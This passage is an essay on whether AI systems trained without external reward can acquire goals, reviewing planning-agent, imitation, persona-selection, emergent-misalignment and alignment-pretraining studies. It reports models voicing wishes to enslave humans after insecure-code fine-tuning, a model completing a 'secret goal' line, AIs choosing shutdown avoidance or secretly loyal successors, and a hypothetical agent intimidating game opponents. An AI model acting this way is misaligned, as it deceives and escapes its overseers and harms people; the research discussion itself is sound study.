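Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have since found agents that plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward, with no built-in planning procedure or model of how the game works.

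The researchers trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

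To check that these plans guided the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take and the long route as its next move. The agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when they edited its path in the last layer, and 80.6% of the time when they edited a box's path. Edits based on random patterns of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

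Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning in a similar network down to its weights. They found that particular channels of activity store the planned moves, and that some weights extend a plan one square at a time. The same weights also carry negative values back from a dead end, which cancels the steps leading to it. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining channels. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks too.

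Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also found that the network's internal values differ from its reward. Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions received more reward, but the values stored in the channels do not depend on a plan's length. The agent normally chooses the shorter route only because a plan along it connects the box and target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

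This difference is harmless, and the agent's main goal is still the one its designers rewarded. The network is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense only if the activity in its channels counts as a kind of score, which is a reasonable interpretation but not the only one. Bush and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. Still, the Sokoban agent represents the outcome it is working towards and uses that representation to choose its moves, so a network's goals can be more than an observer's description of its behavior.

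### Agents that compute their own reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed external reward altogether. Their agents played 48 Atari games and explored six other environments without receiving a score or any signal that a game had ended. The only reward was one that the learning system computed for itself:

intrinsic reward = squared difference between the predicted next observation and the actual one

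The agent makes predictions about a compressed version of the screen and gets a large reward where it predicts badly. As its predictions improve, familiar places stop giving it reward, so it has to look elsewhere.

The best version of these agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. When both players in the table-tennis game Pong were driven by curiosity, the rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

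The agents also learned to avoid dying, although death carried no penalty. Death sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so dying was boring. Nobody had specified survival as a goal, and nothing like natural selection had favoured agents that survived. Survival was an instrumental goal, as it is for Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching machine, but here it appeared in an experiment.

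In some games, agents driven by curiosity did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity often works because game designers place new sights along the path to victory. If so, the designers supplied part of the goal. The researchers also added a television to a maze and let agents switch it to a random channel. The endless surprises greatly slowed agents that were also learning to reach a rewarded room.

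Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used a different intrinsic reward to teach an agent many skills at once. Before each attempt, the system picks a skill number z at random. A second network, the discriminator, watches the states s that the agent reaches and tries to guess the number:

intrinsic reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number, and p is the probability of picking that number. With six equally likely skills, a discriminator that guesses at random gives the correct number a probability of 1/6, and the reward is zero. If it gives the correct number a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 1.69. Each skill therefore gets the most reward in states that the other skills do not visit.

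Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and do flips, though no one had asked them to. Some skills happened to solve standard test tasks, such as balancing a pole, even though the system had never received the reward for those tasks. The designers specified only that the skills should be distinguishable from one another, and the particular behaviours came from what each robot's body could do.

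A defender of premise 1 could say that such rewards are external after all, since programmers wrote the formulas. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. They think supervised learning and language models fail both tests. A curious agent seems to pass the first test, because nobody has to tell it what surprised it, but its standard came from a programmer. The same objection would apply to people, though, since their curiosity came from genes they did not choose.

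In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) explains why these agents have not developed ever richer goals. Many intrinsic rewards allow an agent to settle down. For example, an agent rewarded for having varied and predictable effects on its surroundings may stay in one small area where it can switch between many states. Belikov proposes experiments in which limited resources would make settling down unsustainable, but these are still plans.

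Curious agents therefore refute premise 1 as stated, because they received no score from outside. But goals might still require some kind of reward, even if the agent computes it itself. Testing this revised premise requires systems that learn without even an intrinsic reward.

### Chess learned from annotated positions

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without having them play any games during training. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion labelled examples. The networks learned to predict these estimates, and a simple rule then chose the move with the best prediction.

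The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching ahead. It could not have done this by memorisation, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. To beat a strong opponent, the system has to keep adjusting its play towards a win whatever the opponent does.

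A network can solve chess puzzles without the programmers' rule to prefer highly rated moves, which one could argue supplied the motive in the system that rated moves. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network only to name Stockfish's best move, and played whichever move it gave the highest probability. That procedure contains no preference for winning, but the network still solved 65.7% of test puzzles, each of which required the whole sequence of correct moves. A network of the same size trained to rate moves solved 83.3%.

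Stockfish's choice of the best move is still an outside judgement. The earlier Maia project avoided even that judgement by training on 12 million human games to predict the moves that players of different levels made. A network that copies people who are trying to win presumably tries to win about as well as they do.

The large network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Stockfish's labels gave every forced win the same value of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves was rated no higher than a checkmate in five. In completely winning positions, the system sometimes switched between plans without making progress, and occasionally drew or even lost. The researchers eventually let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the system's success in finishing games is partly due to Stockfish. Without that help, the system aimed for positions that Stockfish rated as winning,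 which is close to aiming for checkmate but not the same. So a system trained without reward can still have a goal that differs from what its designers had in mind.

The chess player got its goal of winning from Stockfish, and ultimately from the people who built Stockfish to win. But premise 1 is about what can move a system to act, and this goal moved the chess player even though it came from elsewhere.

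### Learning to learn by imitation

A chess player of this kind cannot pick up a new aim from experience. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a model that can. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of small tasks and recorded each learner's observations, actions and rewards, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the learners' next actions. They used the standard imitation loss but gave the model a long stretch of a learner's history for each prediction.

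The model read the rewards as part of the histories, but they never determined the size or direction of an update to its parameters. Because the learners kept improving, the model could predict them well only by working out how a learner would improve on its recent attempts.

One of the tasks was the Dark Room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent knew its own position and had 20 steps per attempt. When the researchers froze the trained model's parameters and put it in new rooms, it explored until it found the goal, then used what it had found to do better on later attempts. A harder version, with an invisible key and door, had 6,561 possible arrangements. The model had seen fewer than 2,000 of them, but it performed almost perfectly when tested on mostly new ones. It also needed less experience than the learners it had copied.

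For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network only on the play of fully trained experts. In most tasks, this network failed to explore or improve. Imitation therefore taught the model to seek reward only when the data showed a learner getting better at earning it. The model's memory also had to span enough attempts, typically two to four, to include that improvement.

Another experiment changed which actions brought the most reward. The model had ten levers and 100 pulls. The better levers were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. The model adapted almost as well as the algorithm it had copied. This counts against the prediction, suggested by Schroeder's account of desire, that a system without reward-based learning would be bad at giving up habits that no longer get results. Schroeder could reply that the model does learn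 from reward, but through temporary changes in its activity rather than changes to its parameters. If so, imitation can produce what he counts as a system with desires.

The model received reward during the test, so a defender of premise 1 might also say that reward motivated it. But the model explored before it had received any reward, and reward could guide it afterwards only because imitation had taught it to respond to reward. Its goal came from the learners it copied and the people who set those learners to maximise reward.

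### Which results refute premise 1

If "reward" means a motivator such as food, pain or praise, every agent described here is a counterexample, because none of them ever received one. If it means a score, the results divide as shown in the table below. The last column covers the narrower claim that remained after the comparison of update rules, that a system gets goals only from training on the consequences of its own actions.

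| Agent | Who in effect supplied the goal | Refutes premise 1? | Refutes the narrower claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun player | Level designers, by accident | No, it only shows that goal and reward can differ | No |
| Sokoban player | Designers of the reward, apart from the cost per step | No, for the same reason | No |
| Curious and skill-learning agents | Programmers of the intrinsic reward, and the environment | Yes | No |
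| Chess player trained on Stockfish's judgements | Stockfish and its programmers | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on learning histories | The reinforcement learners it copied | Yes | Yes |

A defender can still point out that somebody's reward or judgement lies behind every goal in the table, and could revise premise 1 to say that every goal traces back to a reward somebody once received. That may well be true, but premise 2 then has to change in the same way. The argument would cover only systems with no reward anywhere in the history of their training data. This excludes language models, because people with appetites, salaries and ambitions wrote the text they learned from.

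### Does ability at hard tasks bring wanting?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that capable AI systems will have goals, wherever those goals come from. On their website If Anyone Builds It, they imagine asking an AI to cure diseases. A system might find a simple drug for Alzheimer's disease without much initiative. Curing ageing, they think, would require a system that works out what it needs to know, designs its own experiments and keeps going when they fail, so they expect training on hard problems to favour persistence.

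Soares uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, to mean that a system keeps returning to some target when obstacles arise. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but it would be reasonable to say that it did if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. A long task in an unpredictable world keeps presenting obstacles, and a system that took up a new target at each one would never finish. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks must want something in this sense.

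He and Yudkowsky add that an AI's target may differ from the one it was trained on. Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It website, they describe an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. The CoinRun results directly support this part of the argument.

The imitation experiments unexpectedly support the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument by showing that persistence can come from copying persistent behaviour as well as from reward. The chess player works around whatever its opponent does, and the model trained on learning histories keeps exploring through long stretches without reward. But training for success at increasingly hard tasks favours more persistence than the data contain, which copying generally does not. The argument is therefore most convincing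 for systems that receive such training, usually with reward, and less so for pure imitators.

One objection is that competence at a task shows a goal only within that task. The chess player tries to win on the board but would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer, and it does not remember its previous move. The model trained on learning histories, if moved to a new room, gives up the old goal square and looks for the new one. A system would behave this way if it pursued a goal only because its present situation called for it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general system as a safety measure, since training on narrow tasks is less likely to produce an optimizer.

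The objection is correct about every agent in these experiments, because none of them could perceive or affect anything outside its game. It doesn't make premise 1 true, since a goal within a task is still a goal, but it supports the weaker conclusion that a system's goals may be limited to its task. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the task of curing ageing is not confined the way a game is.

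A network may also learn different boundaries for a task than its trainers intended. The agent that learned to collect keys could see the ones it already held, displayed in a corner of the screen. Its designers did not consider this display part of the maze, but the agent sometimes spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach those keys, leaving the last chests unopened.

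## Systems trained only to predict text

The chess player that learned from Stockfish's judgements acquired a single aim because all of its training data served that aim, whereas a base model learns from millions of writers who wanted different things. Base models are also the closest real example of capable systems trained without external reward, so if training without reward makes a system indifferent, base models should be indifferent.

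### Predicting people means modelling their aims

People's reasons for writing affect which words come next. A letter asking for a loan continues differently from a letter refusing one, even if both open with the same remarks about the weather. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give the harder example of an interview transcript in which a physics professor considers a student's question in silence before answering. To predict the answer well, a model has to predict what the professor was thinking.

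Andreas (2022) developed this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claiming that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough, partial picture of what the writer believes, wants and intends. The paper also claims that this picture then shapes what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape what they write.

Andreas demonstrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one list of statements, A. Another third believe a different list, B, and the rest believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. He trained a small network from scratch to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

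Predicting this encyclopedia well requires inferring which type of author is writing. At the start of an article, each type has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first statement comes from list A. An A author would always write such a statement, while an author who believes both lists would do so half the time, if the lists are equally long and do not overlap. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of an A author, and after five A statements in a row they are 32 to 1. On the same assumptions, perfect reasoning would identify the type of author after five statements about 98% of the time. Andreas trained a simple probe on the network's internal activity at that point, and the probe also identified the type 98% of the time. When he then set the network's internal state to the average for A articles, the network wrote like an A author in 89% of cases.

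Real text gives similar results. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. Its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing it high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

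Statisticians call this kind of inference conditioning, which means narrowing a range of possibilities to those that fit what has been observed. A prompt works by conditioning. Lin and colleagues, whose results Andreas also reviews, tested models on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave any information about the test questions, and the models' parameters stayed the same.

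A prompt can therefore make a model produce text that serves an aim, whether or not the model has aims of its own. Andreas thinks the encyclopedia network clearly has no intentions as a whole, because it writes as an A author in one article and as a B author in the next.

### The case that the predictor wants nothing

There is a good argument that pretraining actively removes any goal of the model's own. Suppose that a base model had a slight preference for ships reaching harbour. Among the sea stories in its training text that begin a certain way, the ship arrives in 60% and sinks in 40%. If the preference led the model to predict 70% and 30% instead, its average loss would be higher than that of an accurate model:

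extra loss = 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

Any preference that shifts the predicted probabilities away from the real ones increases the loss, so gradient descent would keep weakening the preference until it no longer affected the predictions.

Pretraining also gives a model no reason to plan, since its outputs never change the text it has to predict next. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that the best way to predict well is often to steer the world towards the prediction, as a scientist does by designing an experiment. Steering could help a system whose predictions affect what happens next, but it cannot lower the loss on a fixed text.

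The argument has limits. The loss constrains a model only on the kinds of text it trains on, so a preference that affected its output only in situations the text never covers would not increase the loss. Real models also never reach the lowest possible loss, and their remaining errors may be consistently biased in one direction. In theory, a model could even have a separate goal and predict accurately as a means to it, although it is hard to see why gradient descent would produce such a model when one without the goal could predict just as well.

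Even where the argument works, the base model is neutral because its training text contains so many conflicting aims, not because it was trained without reward. A network trained, also without reward, only on stories by captains who always reach harbour would steer every story to harbour without increasing its loss, just as the chess network steers every game towards a win. The same training pressure that works against the model having goals of its own also pushes it to reproduce other people's goals accurately, since a model that lost track of the storm halfway through a captain's speech would predict the rest of the speech badly.

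### The persona selection model

After pretraining, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. The simplest method is to prompt it with sample conversations (one team used fourteen) in which an assistant answers helpfully, followed by a new question. The most likely continuation is then another helpful answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training does much the same thing more thoroughly.

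The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so training on an answer to a question makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

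A model can express a motive that no one would have trained it to have. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips", a common goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal, so the model presumably picked it up from text about AI. Completing a leading sentence is weak evidence that a model *has* a goal, but the example shows that the content of an apparent motive can come from the text a model is trained on.

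The researchers are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does, and they describe two views at opposite extremes. The first is that the language model is a neutral simulation engine, like a computer's operating system. Any goals belong to the simulated character, not to the engine, just as people's goals don't belong to the laws of physics. The second, called the shoggoth view after a monster from horror fiction, is that the language model is itself an agent with alien aims, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop.

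An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, if developers trained a model to keep users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever persona each user found most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

The most relevant test uses an imaginary coin flip. A user writes that a coin will decide which of two tasks the model must do, and the text stops just before the result. One task is among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice. The other is among those it least prefers, such as planning the release of toxic chemicals into a city's water. In this example, Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result that assigned it the dice task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the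 time. Across 50 versions of the test, it gave substantially higher probabilities to the results that assigned it the task it preferred. The base model from which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

This is unusually direct evidence that a pretrained model can be indifferent between outcomes when its post-trained successor is not. But the test covered only tasks that the post-trained Assistant likes or dislikes, so it would have missed any other preferences the pretrained model had.

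Sonnet 4.5's result fits poorly with a strict version of the neutral-engine view, because the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but they accept that the language model itself may have acquired the preference. They also point out that programs like AlphaZero became purposeful without any human characters to draw on, so post-training on a much larger scale could produce agency that does not belong to any persona. A shoggoth that arose this way would be a product of reward training, so the possibility of one would be no reason to expect hidden aims in a base model.

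### Insecure code and wishes to dominate

In early 2025, researchers found that supervised training could produce apparent motives that nobody had intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each response was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. None of the requests mentioned security. The model learned by imitating the responses, without a reward signal.

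As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning another model classified them as harmful. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, while in others it praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After the same fine-tuning, the more capable GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. The team calls the effect emergent misalignment.

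In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect also disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. They infer that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal. The persona selection model predicts the same thing, since someone who secretly plants flaws is more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies them on request.

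The results show that a model can start to voice a wish to dominate people without any reward for doing so, but not that it would work towards domination. A model that praises dictatorship in one answer out of five does not have dictatorship as a goal, even in the behavioural sense. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and warn that their questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice.

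### Where the malice comes from

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the model's features before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

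The OpenAI team's explanation requires only prediction. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Malicious characters are more likely to write flawed code, so strengthening them helps the model predict flawed code. This also makes the model more likely to say other things those characters would say. The change is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 0.1%.

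*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to human writing. Among the million web documents searched, those that activated the features most strongly included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of coercive control, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces.

Further training on such documents did not reliably bring out malice, although one might expect it to if models absorb malice from them. The team cleaned up the human-written documents, paired each with a suitable prompt and fine-tuned three of the models on up to 1,000 of them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When the same model was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, the rate rose to 10.42%, with less than 10%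 of its answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random web documents produced a rate of only 3.96%, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned models were slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than creating a new one. This would explain why training on a villain's web page has little effect, since the page does not read like anything an assistant would say. It also fits the behavior of base models, which are trained on text about countless villains and can write like one without doing so all the time.

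In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the model takes on an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how closely 822 test prompts resembled the fine-tuning data. After the training, prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found no such pattern when they told a model to play an evil character. When they rewrote some of the datasets in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, the effect fell by 52.5% on average even though the content was the same.

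Harmful fine-tuning also seems to damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent, and the drop was larger than after training on secure code.

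Both studies count against the idea that training on insecure code gives a model a new standing goal. A system that wanted to dominate people should show it wherever it had the chance, but these models became less malicious as prompts became less like the training data, and less stable in any role. The studies are compatible with the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens malicious characters in some contexts, and the steering experiments establish only that claim.

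### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text also includes a great deal about AI, and a model that plays an AI assistant could draw on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. They told each model in a prompt that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always misaligned but useful for many possible goals. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

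The training text for some of the models also included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced similar situations and behaved either badly or well. The team wrote no documents for about a third of the scenarios, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices where documents covered the scenario | Misaligned choices in the other scenarios |
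|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results all come from base models, before any post-training. Tice and colleagues describe them as evidence that models fulfil the expectations about AI in their training text, whether good or bad. The evidence is much stronger for good expectations. A model choosing at random between the two actions would be misaligned 50% of the time, so rates of 45% and 51% are both close to no preference. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference in scenarios they did not cover, while the documents about good behaviour produced a strong preference that extended to new scenarios.

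A model trained without reward chose the same kind of outcome in more than nine out of ten scenarios. Its preference was for good behaviour, but that counts against the argument that a system trained without reward has no motivation as much as a preference for bad behaviour would. The test consisted of single multiple-choice questions and gave the model no opportunity to act, so the model may only have been predicting what an AI assistant would choose. But if a system is deployed as an assistant, its prediction of what the assistant would choose is also its choice.

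The preference survived later training on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When both models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

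### Which results come from base models

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment cannot show what happens without reward, because they began with models that had already been trained with it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are commercial assistants. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that had received no safety training, but OpenAI had trained that version using a reward model too. Vetter and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models. Li and colleagues, like Costa and Vicente, use "base" to mean the model before harmful fine-tuning, which was already an assistant. Even the sample stories that Andreas uses to introduce his argument come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

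Betley and colleagues ran one test on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so the team put the questions inside a programming task and looked for misaligned statements in the program it wrote. The base model made misaligned statements at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. It also made them at a higher rate than the post-trained version of the same model.

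The exact rates mean little, because insecure code is hard to distinguish from malice in this setting. One program used a script to display the message "join my cult", which could count as either. The team required answers to be much more coherent than usual and checked by hand that most of the remaining ones contained something worse than insecure code. The comparison with secure code is still good evidence that the effect does not depend on earlier reward training.

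A recent base model might also pick up motives that reward training first produced in another system. The web now contains a great deal of text by and about chatbots, most of them trained with reward, and Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones.

Filtering out suspicious text may not solve this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666 or 187, the California penal code section for murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. However, those sequences all came from one misaligned model. Web text mixes the output of many models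 with human writing, so the hidden signals may be much weaker there.

Several experiments also use model-written text by design. Language models produced the insecure code, and Tice and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini and other recent models to write their documents about AI. The table shows how the two problems affect each result.

| Result | Had the model itself received reward training? | Main remaining doubt |
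|---|---|---|
| Andreas's encyclopedia network infers its authors | No | The authors have beliefs but no real aims |
| The Amazon network tracks reviewers' attitudes | No | An attitude to a product is a very simple motive |
| The base model of Sonnet 4.5 shows no preference in the coin flip | No | The test covered only the Assistant's preferences |
| Tice and colleagues' base models follow stories about AI | No | Reward-trained models wrote the stories |
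| Qwen's base model turns malicious after insecure code | No | A model wrote the code, and malice is hard to separate from bad code |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 voice wishes to dominate | Yes | Earlier reward may have contributed |

None of the base models in the table showed a goal that persisted across prompts. They fit the neutral-engine view fairly well, and to that extent people who expect a pure predictor to have no goals of its own may be right. But the same models wrote in support of whatever outlook their training text or prompt suggested, and a small amount of additional text could give the assistant character a consistent preference.

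Motives that come from a chatbot's output do not save premise 1, just as the chess player's reliance on Stockfish did not. But they leave open whether human writing alone could give a language model a lasting motive. The Maia chess project, whose networks learned to play from human games alone, suggests that human records can be enough when everyone in them wants the same thing. Researchers could test whether ordinary prose can also be enough by pretraining a model on text from before chatbots existed and then fine-tuning it on questions and answers that people wrote. Vetter and colleagues propose the fine-tuning step, which would also show whether their human-written documents failed because people wrote them or because they were not in the form of answers.

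## From having a goal to acting in the real world

In Tice and colleagues' test, base models could choose between answers but had no way to act on their choices. Even if a system has a goal, whether from reward, imitation or an accident of level design, three more conditions must hold before it acts on that goal in the world. The goal has to concern the world and not only the training task. The system has to start acting, either on its own initiative or at somebody's request. And it needs the means to act, such as an internet connection, a bank account or a robot arm. If any of these is missing, the system won't act on its goal in the world, so each is a possible reason to expect indifference that doesn't directly depend on reward.

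### Can a machine care about real stamps?

One reason to doubt that a machine's goal could be about the world is that the machine never has direct contact with the world. It receives numbers, builds an internal model from them and works on that model, so the model may seem to be all it could care about.

A thought experiment tests this reasoning on a robot that seems to collect stamps. When offered a choice of trinkets, the robot always picks the option that leads to the most stamps, and it takes dice and bottle caps only if it can soon trade them for stamps. Some philosophers then discover that the robot knows its inventory only through sensors. They conclude that it can't be collecting stamps and must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

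Somebody finds the counter and offers either to give the robot one stamp or to add ten to the counter without giving it a stamp. The robot takes the stamp, even when the offered increase is astronomically large. To save their theory, the philosophers suppose that the robot gets some further inner satisfaction from refusing, and that this always outweighs whatever it refused. Their theory now fits any choice the robot could make, so it predicts nothing.

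Their mistake was to assume that the program is in closer touch with its memory than with its inventory. The counter and the inventory are both physical things that the robot's actions can change, and in both cases the program has to predict how. Two different machines are possible:

stamp collector: take the action with the highest predicted number of stamps

counter maximiser: take the action with the highest predicted counter reading

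Both systems do all their calculations internally, but they rank actions by different predicted quantities. An engineer could build either one. They behave identically while the counter is accurate, so an offer like the one above is needed to tell them apart.

The stamp collector and the counter maximiser would also respond differently to counterfeits. The stamp collector might accept a good forgery by mistake, but it has a reason to examine its stamps and keep its camera clean, because acting on a false model will get it fewer stamps. The counter maximiser has no such reason, since it would do just as well with a camera pointed at a photograph of stamps, provided the counter went up.

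So a machine that knows only its own model can still have a goal about things outside that model, at least in the behavioural sense of "goal". The thought experiment doesn't show that training would produce such a machine, because it stipulates what the robot chooses. If the stamps and the counter had always agreed in training, the data would have fitted a machine that sought stamps and one that sought a high count equally well, just as Langosco and colleagues' mazes fitted both an agent that sought yellow things and one that sought lines. The thought experiment also applies only to systems that rank actions by their predicted results. A base model continuing a sea story does not obviously do this, so it is premature to ask what the model cares about until something makes it choose.

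### Winning outside the game

Some people conclude that an AI system is motivated to act in the real world whenever real events can affect what it is trying to achieve, even if its goal is only about a game. For example, an AI that plays an online shooting game might want only to win. If it found out who its human opponents were, it could use the game's chat to unsettle them with embarrassing facts about their families and win more often.

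A causal connection between a game and the real world is not enough to make a game-playing system act in the real world. Real events can affect AlphaZero's games, since anyone can cut the power, but its search considers only legal moves and it has no representation of the power supply. To win by intimidating opponents over a chat channel, a player would have to represent them as people with lives outside the game, have some action whose effects reach them there, and take those effects into account when choosing what to do. Its goal would also have to count a win by intimidation as a win. A network that had learned to aim for accurate shooting, because accurate shooting always led to victory in training, would gain nothing from the chat channel.

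Ordinary practice at the game would not provide all this. If the system had trained only against copies of itself, no message could have embarrassed an opponent, so training could not have reinforced sending one for that purpose. Training could fill the gap fairly directly by including either games in which an action outside normal play improved the result often enough for reward to strengthen it, or demonstrations by players who cheat in this way.

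A less direct way requires no examples of cheating in this game. A system that already knew a lot about people, and generally looked for whatever would raise its chance of success, could combine the two the first time an opportunity arose. Pretraining on web text supplies the knowledge. Reinforcement learning across many different environments might supply the habit, since varied tasks favour planning in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. A language model set to play the game is therefore more likely to act outside it than a successor to AlphaZero would be.

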